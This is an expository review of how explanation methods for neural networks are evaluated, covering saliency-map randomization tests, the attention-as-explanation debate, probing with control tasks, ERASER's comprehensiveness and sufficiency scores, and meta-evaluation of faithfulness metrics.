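The experiment used handwritten digits and a black baseline, and it included the black pixels when comparing maps. Integrated gradients scales each pixel's score by its distance from the baseline, so a black pixel gets exactly zero whatever the network does. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black. Two maps of absolute values that share zeros at 80% of their pixels and are unrelated everywhere else still have a Spearman correlation of about 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly excluded the black pixels, randomizing the output layer lowered the correlation to around 0.4. It could not fall much further, because the method multiplies even a random gradient by the same digit, and two random vectors multiplied by the same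 image had an average correlation of 0.424.

The other choice was to drop the signs. In the toy classifier, with a = 1, b = 5, c = 0 and a black baseline, the integrated gradients are (3, 5, 0) before randomization and (−1, 10, 0) afterwards. Without signs, both maps rank b first, a second and c last, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, a falls below c in the second map, and the correlation is 0.5. On the real digits, the signed correlation over all pixels fell to zero. In colored maps that kept the signs, parts of an 8 switched from evidence for the class to evidence against it as the weights changed.

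Sundararajan and Taly examined one method, integrated gradients, on one data set, and argued only that the test had not shown the method to be untrustworthy. They agreed that people look at the heatmaps rather than the attribution values. A heatmap that drops the signs of those values still shows much the same bird when the network is random, so integrated gradients passes the test when judged by its signed values but fails when judged by the usual heatmap.

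### Half digits and paired photographs

Sundararajan and Taly had questioned how the test compares maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of images. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network relies on it and a random network also responds to it. A good method could therefore give similar maps for both networks.

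They described the problem with a causal graph of four variables: the task, the image, the network (trained or random) and the saliency map. Arrows run from the image and the network to the map, because the method uses both. Arrows also run from the task to the image and to the network, because the task determines which pictures the tester uses and what the trained network has learned. The network and the map are therefore connected by a second route, which goes back from the network to the task and then through the image to the map. In causal inference this is a back-door path, and it can make one variable appear to affect another when it doesn't, or hide a real effect. The standard remedy is to compare the networks within each task and then average over tasks:

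effect of the network on the map of image x = sum over tasks t of [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case where the sum includes only ordinary tasks.

"Confounding" seems too strong a word here, because Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks on the same image and task, which already blocks the back-door path. But they did generalize from a few tasks in which one object dominates the picture, so that part of the objection is correct.

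Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random network does not single out:

- They deleted the bottom half of a digit with a probability of one half and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. The guided backpropagation maps of this network were clearly different from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for one network and the digit for the other.
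- They joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of five classes. Guided backpropagation marked the espresso for this network, but marked both halves for a random network.

The plain gradient did equally well, so these tests give no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. The method can still mislead on ordinary photographs, where a random network can produce a convincing map. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that a carefully run sanity check may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

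### Noise with a near-perfect score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two metrics. They ran an occlusion test, similar to the deletion curve, on three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images, replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, the gradient times the input, and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation had done much worse than these three in the randomization test.

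The conflict does not show which test is at fault. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that occlusion produces implausible images and that its results vary with the type of occlusion. Most of them had also helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, as Sundararajan and Taly had invented integrated gradients. Their stronger argument is an analysis of the randomization test itself, beginning with SSIM. For a patch from map A and the matching patch from map B,

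SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

The μ's are the means of the two patches, the σ²'s are their variances, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The covariance σ_AB measures how much the values in the two patches rise and fall together. If both patches have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, with C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009, the first factor is 1 and the result depends only on the covariance.

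| Effect of randomizing the network (invented numbers) | Covariance | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The map stays the same | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| The map keeps most of its pattern | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| The map is fresh random noise each time | 0 | 0.01 |

In these tests, low similarity counts as good, so noise gets the best score. Binder and colleagues proved that, as long as the covariance is not negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and they proved similar results for Spearman's correlation and mean squared error. A program that fills the map with random numbers, ignoring both the image and the network, would score about as well as any real method can. In the earlier calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, the average SSIM between gradient maps and random noise was about 0.0003. They took this to show that a high value is meaningful, but it also shows that a low value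 may reflect only noise.

Gradient maps of deep networks look much like noise, with unrelated values at neighboring pixels, and Binder and colleagues argued that this helps the gradient pass randomization tests. Computing the gradient twice on the same network gives the same map, so a repeat run is enough to distinguish it from a random number generator. However, a repeat run would not detect a method whose maps change completely after any small disturbance of the network.

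### What random upper layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues also argued that faithful maps should stay partly the same in this test, because randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map gives that pixel a value near zero whether the upper weights are learned or random. They kept everything up to layer 12 of VGG-16, another image classifier, and randomized the rest five times. Layer-wise relevance propagation still marked the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, and left the grass and the surface of a lake mostly blank.

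Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. Suppose a neuron has two groups of positive inputs, and every input in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. The neuron's weights are random with an average of zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than

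½ − (1/π) arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(number of weak inputs / number of strong inputs)

With groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. Regions that strongly activated the last intact layer will therefore probably also dominate the randomized network's output, and a faithful map should show that.

Some networks have connections that copy a signal past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, and its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The saliency map from layer-wise relevance propagation barely changed, which was accurate because the network's output had not changed much.

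In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that randomizing only the top layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 reduced their ImageNet accuracy to about 0.1%, which is chance level. A map meant to explain why the network chose "junco" over "robin" should change a great deal after this randomization, but a map meant only to show which regions drive the output, whatever the output is, can stay similar. Whether similarity counts as a failure therefore depends on which kind of explanation the user wants.

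Binder and colleagues accepted that an explanation should change when the network's behavior does. In their view, the test can show whether randomization affects a map, but researchers should not use the size of the effect to rank methods that pass.

### Two attempts at repair

Hedström and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Binder's paper, tried to fix the test so that its scores could be compared. They had presented a first version at a workshop as *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). Their Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) computes the map for 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and averages the results before comparing networks, which removes some of the noise that had favored the gradient. Gradient methods did worse under the smooth version, and guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16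 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes seems to explain little of the gap.

They also randomized from the bottom up, which destroys the strong lower-layer signals first. Every method's maps then changed more, including those from guided backpropagation, which had looked almost unaffected in the top-down order. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and randomizes the whole network at once. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and computes their entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. Entropy is low when most values fall into a few bins and high when they are spread out. The score is the relative increase:

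score = [ξ(map of random network) − ξ(map of trained network)] / ξ(map of trained network)

If the entropy rises from 3.0 to 3.6, the score is 0.2. The reasoning is that a random network has more disordered outputs, so a faithful map should become more disordered too. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result.

Efficient MPRT no longer measures whether the map has changed. If every value moved to a different pixel, the bins would hold the same numbers as before and the score would be zero. Purely random maps, which Hedström and colleagues used as a control, also score lower than under the original test because they are equally disordered before and after randomization. In some settings, though, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked slightly below the control.

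To check reliability, Hedström and colleagues disturbed the images and networks slightly or severely and scored each test from 0 to 1 on whether it responded as it should. One of the new versions came first in all 16 comparisons. The differences were often tiny, such as 0.651 against 0.650, and no version scored above 0.74.

Hedström and colleagues concluded that all ten attribution methods pass the yes-or-no test, because each method's output changed to some extent when the network was randomized. By that standard the test rejects very little, and even random numbers pass. Adebayo and colleagues had asked for a substantial change but did not say how much would be enough.

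### A pass mark in 2025 and 2026

None of the critics disputed that an explanation of a network must depend on the network. The test can still reject a method whose maps stay the same on tasks where the trained and random networks should differ. The objections rule out using it to rank methods, and later papers mostly treat it as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls both of the 2018 checks necessary but not sufficient. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the weight test to Aurora, a weather forecasting model, and warned that passing does not establish scientific validity. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) reported that its new attribution method passed with a score of 0.051, where values near zero are good.

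Researchers still choose their own measures for deciding whether a saliency method passes a randomization test. *P-TAME* (2025) counted a sharp drop in SSIM as success, although noise would produce the same drop. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used rank correlation and ordinary correlation. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. It randomized its image classifier and found a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the maps before and after, which looks like a clear failure. But their rank correlation was −0.163, and their top-ranked 10% of regions overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would produce. The paper explains that smooth maps inflate the cosine, and counts the other two figures as evidence that the method depends on the network.

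The order in which layers are randomized also affects the results. For one layer, *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reported a correlation of −0.15 with top-down randomization, 0.03 with bottom-up randomization and 0.60 when only that layer was randomized.

Some later work has adopted the repaired tests. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) included Efficient MPRT among its metrics for satellite and aerial images. The software library *xai_evals* (2025) offers Smooth MPRT, but spells out MPRT as "Mean Pixelwise Robustness" and treats a low score as a sign that small changes do not affect the explanation. In the original test, a low score means the explanation did change.

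*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes comparing the calculations behind saliency maps rather than the maps themselves. It treats an attribution as a set of weighted paths from the output back to the pixels and measures the distance between two such sets. This distance can distinguish a trained network from a randomized one even when their heatmaps look alike. The comparison is useful for studying a method but does not help a user who sees only the heatmap.

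Guided backpropagation also stayed in use after failing the randomization test in 2018. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) used it as a baseline, and at its best layer it scored 2.302 on a pixel-flipping test, compared with 1.851 for integrated gradients. Some areas of research have not adopted the randomization test. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for attention-based models that combine different types of data, such as images and text, found no study that had used one.

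## Attention weights and probes in language research, 2018 to 2023

Many language models compute attention weights, one number for each word of the input. Researchers used these weights as an explanation that needed no extra method, displaying them as a heatmap over the text, much like a saliency map over a photograph. In 2019 they began to dispute whether such heatmaps are faithful. They had a parallel dispute about probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations.

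### How attention weights work

The networks in the first dispute classify a text in three steps. An encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. An attention layer gives each hidden state a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes the weighted average. A final layer turns this average into a prediction. A word with a weight of 0.8 supplies most of the average, but it may not have caused most of the prediction.

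The encoder can make attention weights harder to interpret. A common type was a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the hidden state at each word can contain information about every other word. Suppose a network gives the words of "a brilliant film" weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the encoder treats each word separately, the three hidden states might be worth 0, 5 and 0 points of positive sentiment, for a weighted average of 4.0. Moving the large weight from "brilliant" to "a" lowers this to 0.5. If the encoder instead spreads information about "brilliant" across the phrase, the hidden states might be worth 3.9, 4.2 and 4.0. The average is then 4.15 with the original weights and 3.94 after the move, so the prediction hardly depends on the attention weights.

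### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, checked whether attention agrees with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left a word out (leave-one-out), then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention and the gradient had an average tau of 0.37 with a recurrent encoder and about 0.65 with a simple encoder that treats each word separately. On newsgroup posts with the recurrent encoder, the average was only about 0.1. On nearly every data set, the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

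Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks without changing anything else. In one test, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In the other, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found very different weights that stayed within this limit. In one negative film review, the network attended mostly to "waste", while the alternative weights emphasized "was". The predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with either set of weights, and the median change from shuffling was 0.006.

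Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in these records identify the disease almost by themselves, and taking attention away from those words did change the prediction.

These results refute the idea that a prediction must have come from the attention pattern in the heatmap. They don't show that the word "waste" was unimportant, since a long negative review contains many clues and a network might reach the same answer from different ones. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this. They also acknowledged that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth, so attention's low correlations with these measures don't prove it wrong.

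### Removing what the network attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard, testing only whether attention correctly ranks the hidden states by importance, regardless of what the encoder had done to the words. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and recorded whether the network's decision changed. The rescaling kept the weighted average of the hidden states from shrinking to a size that never occurred in training.

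Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random item, as it should, but most removals had little effect. In networks that attend to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same after either removal on each of four data sets of reviews and questions.

Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights in ranked order, highest first, until the network's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually beat a random order, but ranking the weights by their gradients often did better. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Some networks' decisions didn't change until nearly all the weights were gone. In networks without an encoder, decisions changed much sooner, and attention did about as well as the gradient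 ranking or better. This supports the view that recurrent encoders spread the evidence across many hidden states.

The experiment shows that attention weights often don't identify the smallest set of hidden states that supports a decision. Attention could still be a rough guide to importance, which is how Serrano and Smith described it.

### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. A network learns its attention layer together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten that layer's output separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation, so finding another does not make it false. If "explanation"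 means a plausible account, only a study with people can test it. If it means a faithful account, they agreed that alternative weights matter, and they proposed four fairer tests on data sets with two classes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first fixed all the attention weights at the same value. On two collections of news texts, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so a network can do these tasks without learned attention weights. They dropped both collections as unsuitable for the debate. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

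In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention normally varies. In the diabetes dataset, the weights for patients without the diagnosis varied a lot between these ordinary training runs, so the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less striking.

The third test fed the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbors. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too. The last test produced the alternative weights by training a whole new network, the adversary, to minimize

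TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ_a and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original network, and α_a and α_b are their attention weights. TVD measures how far the predictions differ, KL measures how far the attention weights differ, and λ sets how much the KL term counts. The adversary therefore learns to match the original network's predictions with different attention weights, using a single set of parameters for every text.

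It often succeeded. On film reviews, an adversary with clearly different attention had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. The weights were harder to move than when Jain and Wallace had changed them one text at a time, though, and they usually made poor guides for the simpler network:

| Weights given to the simpler network | F1, diabetes | F1, film reviews | F1, anemia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
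| All equal | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.920 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.931 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.932 |

The table shows that ordinary attention weights mark words that are informative about the label, so the weights are not arbitrary. But this is partly a fact about the data, a difficulty ROAR also had, and it does not show that the original network relied on those words. The evidence from the adversary is limited in a similar way, because two networks can make the same predictions for different reasons, and each heatmap could be correct about its own network.

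The debate over attention as an explanation remained unsettled. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggested that anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words can instead use saliency methods, which researchers designed for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) used human studies to examine plausibility. They considered only tasks where attention agreed well with other importance measures, but still concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation for increasing people's trust in a model. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) did not expect the debate to end soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

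### Probes that succeed on untrained networks

To build a probe, a researcher records a network's activations for many words and trains a small classifier on them to predict, for example, each word's part of speech. If the classifier is accurate on new sentences, the researcher concludes that the network encodes parts of speech.

In 2018, Zhang and Bowman found that a probe's high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the network has learned grammar. Probes did almost as well on a network whose recurrent layers had random, untrained weights as on a trained one. The random layers passed on enough information about each word for the probe to learn the task on its own. The trained network's advantage grew when the probe had fewer examples to learn from.

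Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in all contexts. In the real task, "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". In the control task it might be tag 17 both times, while "dog" is tag 5. These tags have no grammatical meaning, so the probe can only recognize each word and memorize its tag. The score is

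selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows results for part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model. The linear probe computes weighted sums of the activations, and the other probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer.

| Activations | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo, first layer | Neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
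| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The two probes on the first layer are almost equally accurate, but the neural network probe can memorize nearly any labeling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual method for restraining probes, did not reliably help. Accuracy can also mislead in the last two rows, where ELMo's second layer seems hardly better than an untrained network even though its probe relies less on word identity.

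Selectivity depends on the assumption that the activations contain nothing that helps with the random tags, but they contain word identity, which is all the control task needs. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that uses the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Some researchers also rejected the preference for simple probes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites Pimentel and colleagues' argument that if the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain, the most accurate probe is best, however complex it is.

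### From what is encoded to what is used

Even a selective probe cannot show that a network uses the information the probe detects. Ravichander and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks encode linguistic properties they don't need for their task. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed a property from the activations and measured whether the network performed worse on its normal task.

Researchers trained a linear probe to predict a property from a model's activations, then erased the directions the probe used. For example, if a probe uses only the first number of the activation (3, 4), erasing its direction leaves (0, 4). They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label.

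Erasing anything can do damage, so they also erased the same number of random directions as a control. The network was BERT, a language model that predicts words, and these are the results for its last layer:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction, intact (%) | Property erased (%) | Random directions erased (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
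| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT needed part-of-speech information to predict words. A probe could also find the starts of phrases in BERT's representations (always guessing the most common label would score 59.3%), but erasing that information did not hurt word prediction. For grammatical relations, the erasure procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions. Removing the same number of random dimensions did almost as much damage, so the result is weak evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical relations to predict words.

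As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the network and retrained its final layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which means that erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information. They did not use Hewitt and Liang's control task, because erasing the directions that a control probe uses removes word identity, which a language model needs.

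The researchers found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from erasing it. This is weak evidence of a general rule, because they tested only six properties and erased a different number of directions for each. The phrase result is enough to show that an encoded property isn't necessarily used, although it too depends on the setup. In the table, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, a slightly larger drop than in the random control.

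The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. Later layers sometimes recovered a property after Elazar and colleagues had erased it from an earlier one, so a small effect does not prove that the network ignores the property. A large effect may come partly from removing correlated information. Training a fresh probe after each erasure does avoid the simpler mistake of removing only a single direction, which *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues cannot test whether information is necessary.

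### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

While these disputes continued, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, tried to give language researchers a common benchmark. It combines seven data sets, including film reviews and articles on medical trials, in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer. Such passages are called rationales. ERASER scores a model's rationales for overlap with the human ones, which measures plausibility, and has two separate scores for faithfulness:

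comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here m is the probability the model gives to its original prediction, x is the text and r is the rationale. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. If that probability falls to 40% without the rationale and 65% with the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the prediction depends on it, and low sufficiency, meaning the prediction depends on little else.

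These scores are one-step versions of the deletion and insertion tests for images, and they share the same weakness because text with words removed is unlike normal text. DeYoung and colleagues described how to measure faithfulness as an open question and offered the scores as a starting point.

### Better scores for the same explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how to exploit a weakness in explanation benchmarks. They trained a detector to recognize whether a text was intact, a rationale alone, or a text without its rationale, and added it to an ordinary classifier. The combined system returned the classifier's normal output for intact texts. It reported 100% confidence in the original prediction for a rationale alone, and 0% for a text without its rationale.

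On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or rationales for normal reviews. With the detector, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best real method scored without it. Sufficiency had less room to improve because the classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the rationale.

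This matters most when a benchmark compares different models, because a developer can raise a model's score by changing how it treats damaged text. Researchers who compare several explanation methods on one ordinary model don't face this manipulation, but the underlying weakness remains.

Hsia and colleagues also found a way to score well on EVAL-X, the separately trained evaluator meant to catch explanations that encode the answer. They highlighted the words in each review that were most typical of the model's predicted label in the training data, using no other information about the model. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, close enough to the model's own 92.5% to pass, and with 100 words it reached 92.4%. A high EVAL-X score can therefore show that the highlighted words are evidence for the label, but not that the model relied on them.

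### What researchers still used in 2026

Control tasks became standard. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as part of the probing method, and researchers have adapted it to new kinds of data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) applied it to models that process images and text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from the written reasoning of two language models. A probe could have succeeded by detecting only how far along the reasoning a state came from, so the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat this control.

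The control can also change a conclusion. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could read the answers to simple tasks from six models. For the colors of objects, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4% of the time on one model, but the control probe scored 88.2%, and there were only about eight colors to choose from. The control overturned the result on all six models. On most of them, adding a suitable vector to the activations still made the model perform the task, so failing to decode a property does not show that the model cannot use it.

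ERASER's scores also remained in use, but later papers define them differently, so a high score can be good in one paper and bad in another. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, presents them as standard measures and questions whether faithfulness metrics agree with each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed decisions instead of measuring probabilities. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) reverses sufficiency so that high is good, and for comprehensiveness removes the cited features one at a time. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both scores to generated text and treats low comprehensiveness as good.

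Researchers still use attention weights as one attribution method among many. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compared them with gradient-based methods on a language model with 70 billion parameters, using revised versions of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. The paper's own method did best on comprehensiveness, but attention and other methods that concentrate on a few words sometimes did better on sufficiency.

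## Testing the metrics themselves, 2019 to 2026

Researchers call the testing of evaluation metrics meta-evaluation. In an early example from 2019, Tomsett and colleagues tested metrics for saliency maps using reliability checks from psychological testing.

### Images as examiners

In one analogy, the network is a person taking a set of tests, each saliency method is one test, and each image is an examiner who scores all the tests. If the metric is reliable, the examiners should rank the tests in roughly the same order.

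Tomsett and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and computed maps for all 10,000 test images with four saliency methods: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the inputs using a formula from game theory. They used their edge detector as a control, and scored the maps with AOPC in both deletion orders and with a metric that deletes one pixel at a time and correlates the drop in the class score with the pixel's relevance. They replaced each deleted pixel with either the data set's average color or a random color.

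The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the rankings on different images (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). The AOPC rows are for 100 deleted pixels.

| Metric | Average color | Random color | Average color, no edge detector | Random color, no edge detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
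| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and the best value here is 0.48. Some of that consistency comes from the edge detector, which the metric regularly ranked near the bottom, and alpha falls to 0.37 without it.

These numbers concern single images, but the averages over 10,000 images were very precise, so a metric can still show which method does better on average. A low alpha could also mean that different methods are better on different images, and then even a perfect metric would rank them inconsistently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on the class. Frogs, for example, scored better than other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first. They did not find out why scores varied by class.

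They also checked whether images that score high with one saliency method score high with the others. The average correlation was between 0.47 and 0.67 for AOPC with the most relevant pixels deleted first, and below 0.2 for the single-pixel metric. They counted a high correlation as a sign of reliability, but it could also arise because some images may lose their class score easily whichever pixels the tester deletes. In that case, the metric partly measures the image instead of the saliency map.

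Finally, they correlated the metrics with each other. The single-pixel metric and AOPC with the most relevant pixels first had a correlation of 0.34 for gradient maps and 0.00 for SHAP. The two deletion orders also reversed the ranking of the methods. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first with the average color, gradient times input ranked highest. When the least relevant were replaced first, it ranked lowest, and the best results came from deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, a control that doesn't use the network. The edge detector beat real methods because it gives low relevance to large patches of a single color, and replacing those patches with another single color has little effect on the network.

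### Disagreement in practice

Users face a similar problem when explanation methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

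The researchers then measured disagreement on four data sets. One measure was the share of top features that two explanations have in common. On COMPAS, which has seven features for each criminal defendant, they compared the top five. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, so a high value on COMPAS is weak evidence that two explanations agree. On news articles, where every word is a feature, they compared the top 11 words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both explanations.

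Some of this disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. On COMPAS, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The two pairs differ in the same way as ranking pixels by weight and by contribution in the toy classifier from the first section, where both rankings were correct.

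Krishna and colleagues ran a separate study of how 25 participants from universities and companies chose between pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is a judgment of plausibility. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule for choosing a method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested using a metric. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, appears to come from these 14 people.

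Using a metric would not necessarily have helped. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on five sets of tabular data:

- The prediction gap changes the top-ranked features slightly and measures how far the output moves.
- The ablation metric disturbs features in ranked order and measures the loss of accuracy across the whole data set, much like a deletion curve.
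- The bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of all the others, and prefers the set closest to the rest.

The researchers first tested the metrics on a simple model whose correct attributions they could calculate. They shuffled a growing share of the explanations onto the wrong inputs, which should steadily worsen a sound metric's score. Only the ablation metric's score worsened steadily. The bottleneck distance barely changed until half the explanations were wrong, and the prediction gap did not move consistently in one direction.

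On the other data, the three metrics' rankings showed little consensus. The prediction gap also depended heavily on its settings. On a collection of spam emails, integrated gradients came first with one baseline when the tester changed up to 11 features, with a second baseline for 12 to 41, and with a third for more than 41. With one kind of noise, random explanations beat one of the real ones.

### Agreement between flawed metrics

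Agreement is weak evidence of quality. Barr and colleagues point out that if the bottleneck distance is used to pick the explanation closest to the others, and most of the candidates are poor, the chosen one will probably be poor too. Counting votes among metrics has the same weakness when the metrics share a flaw.

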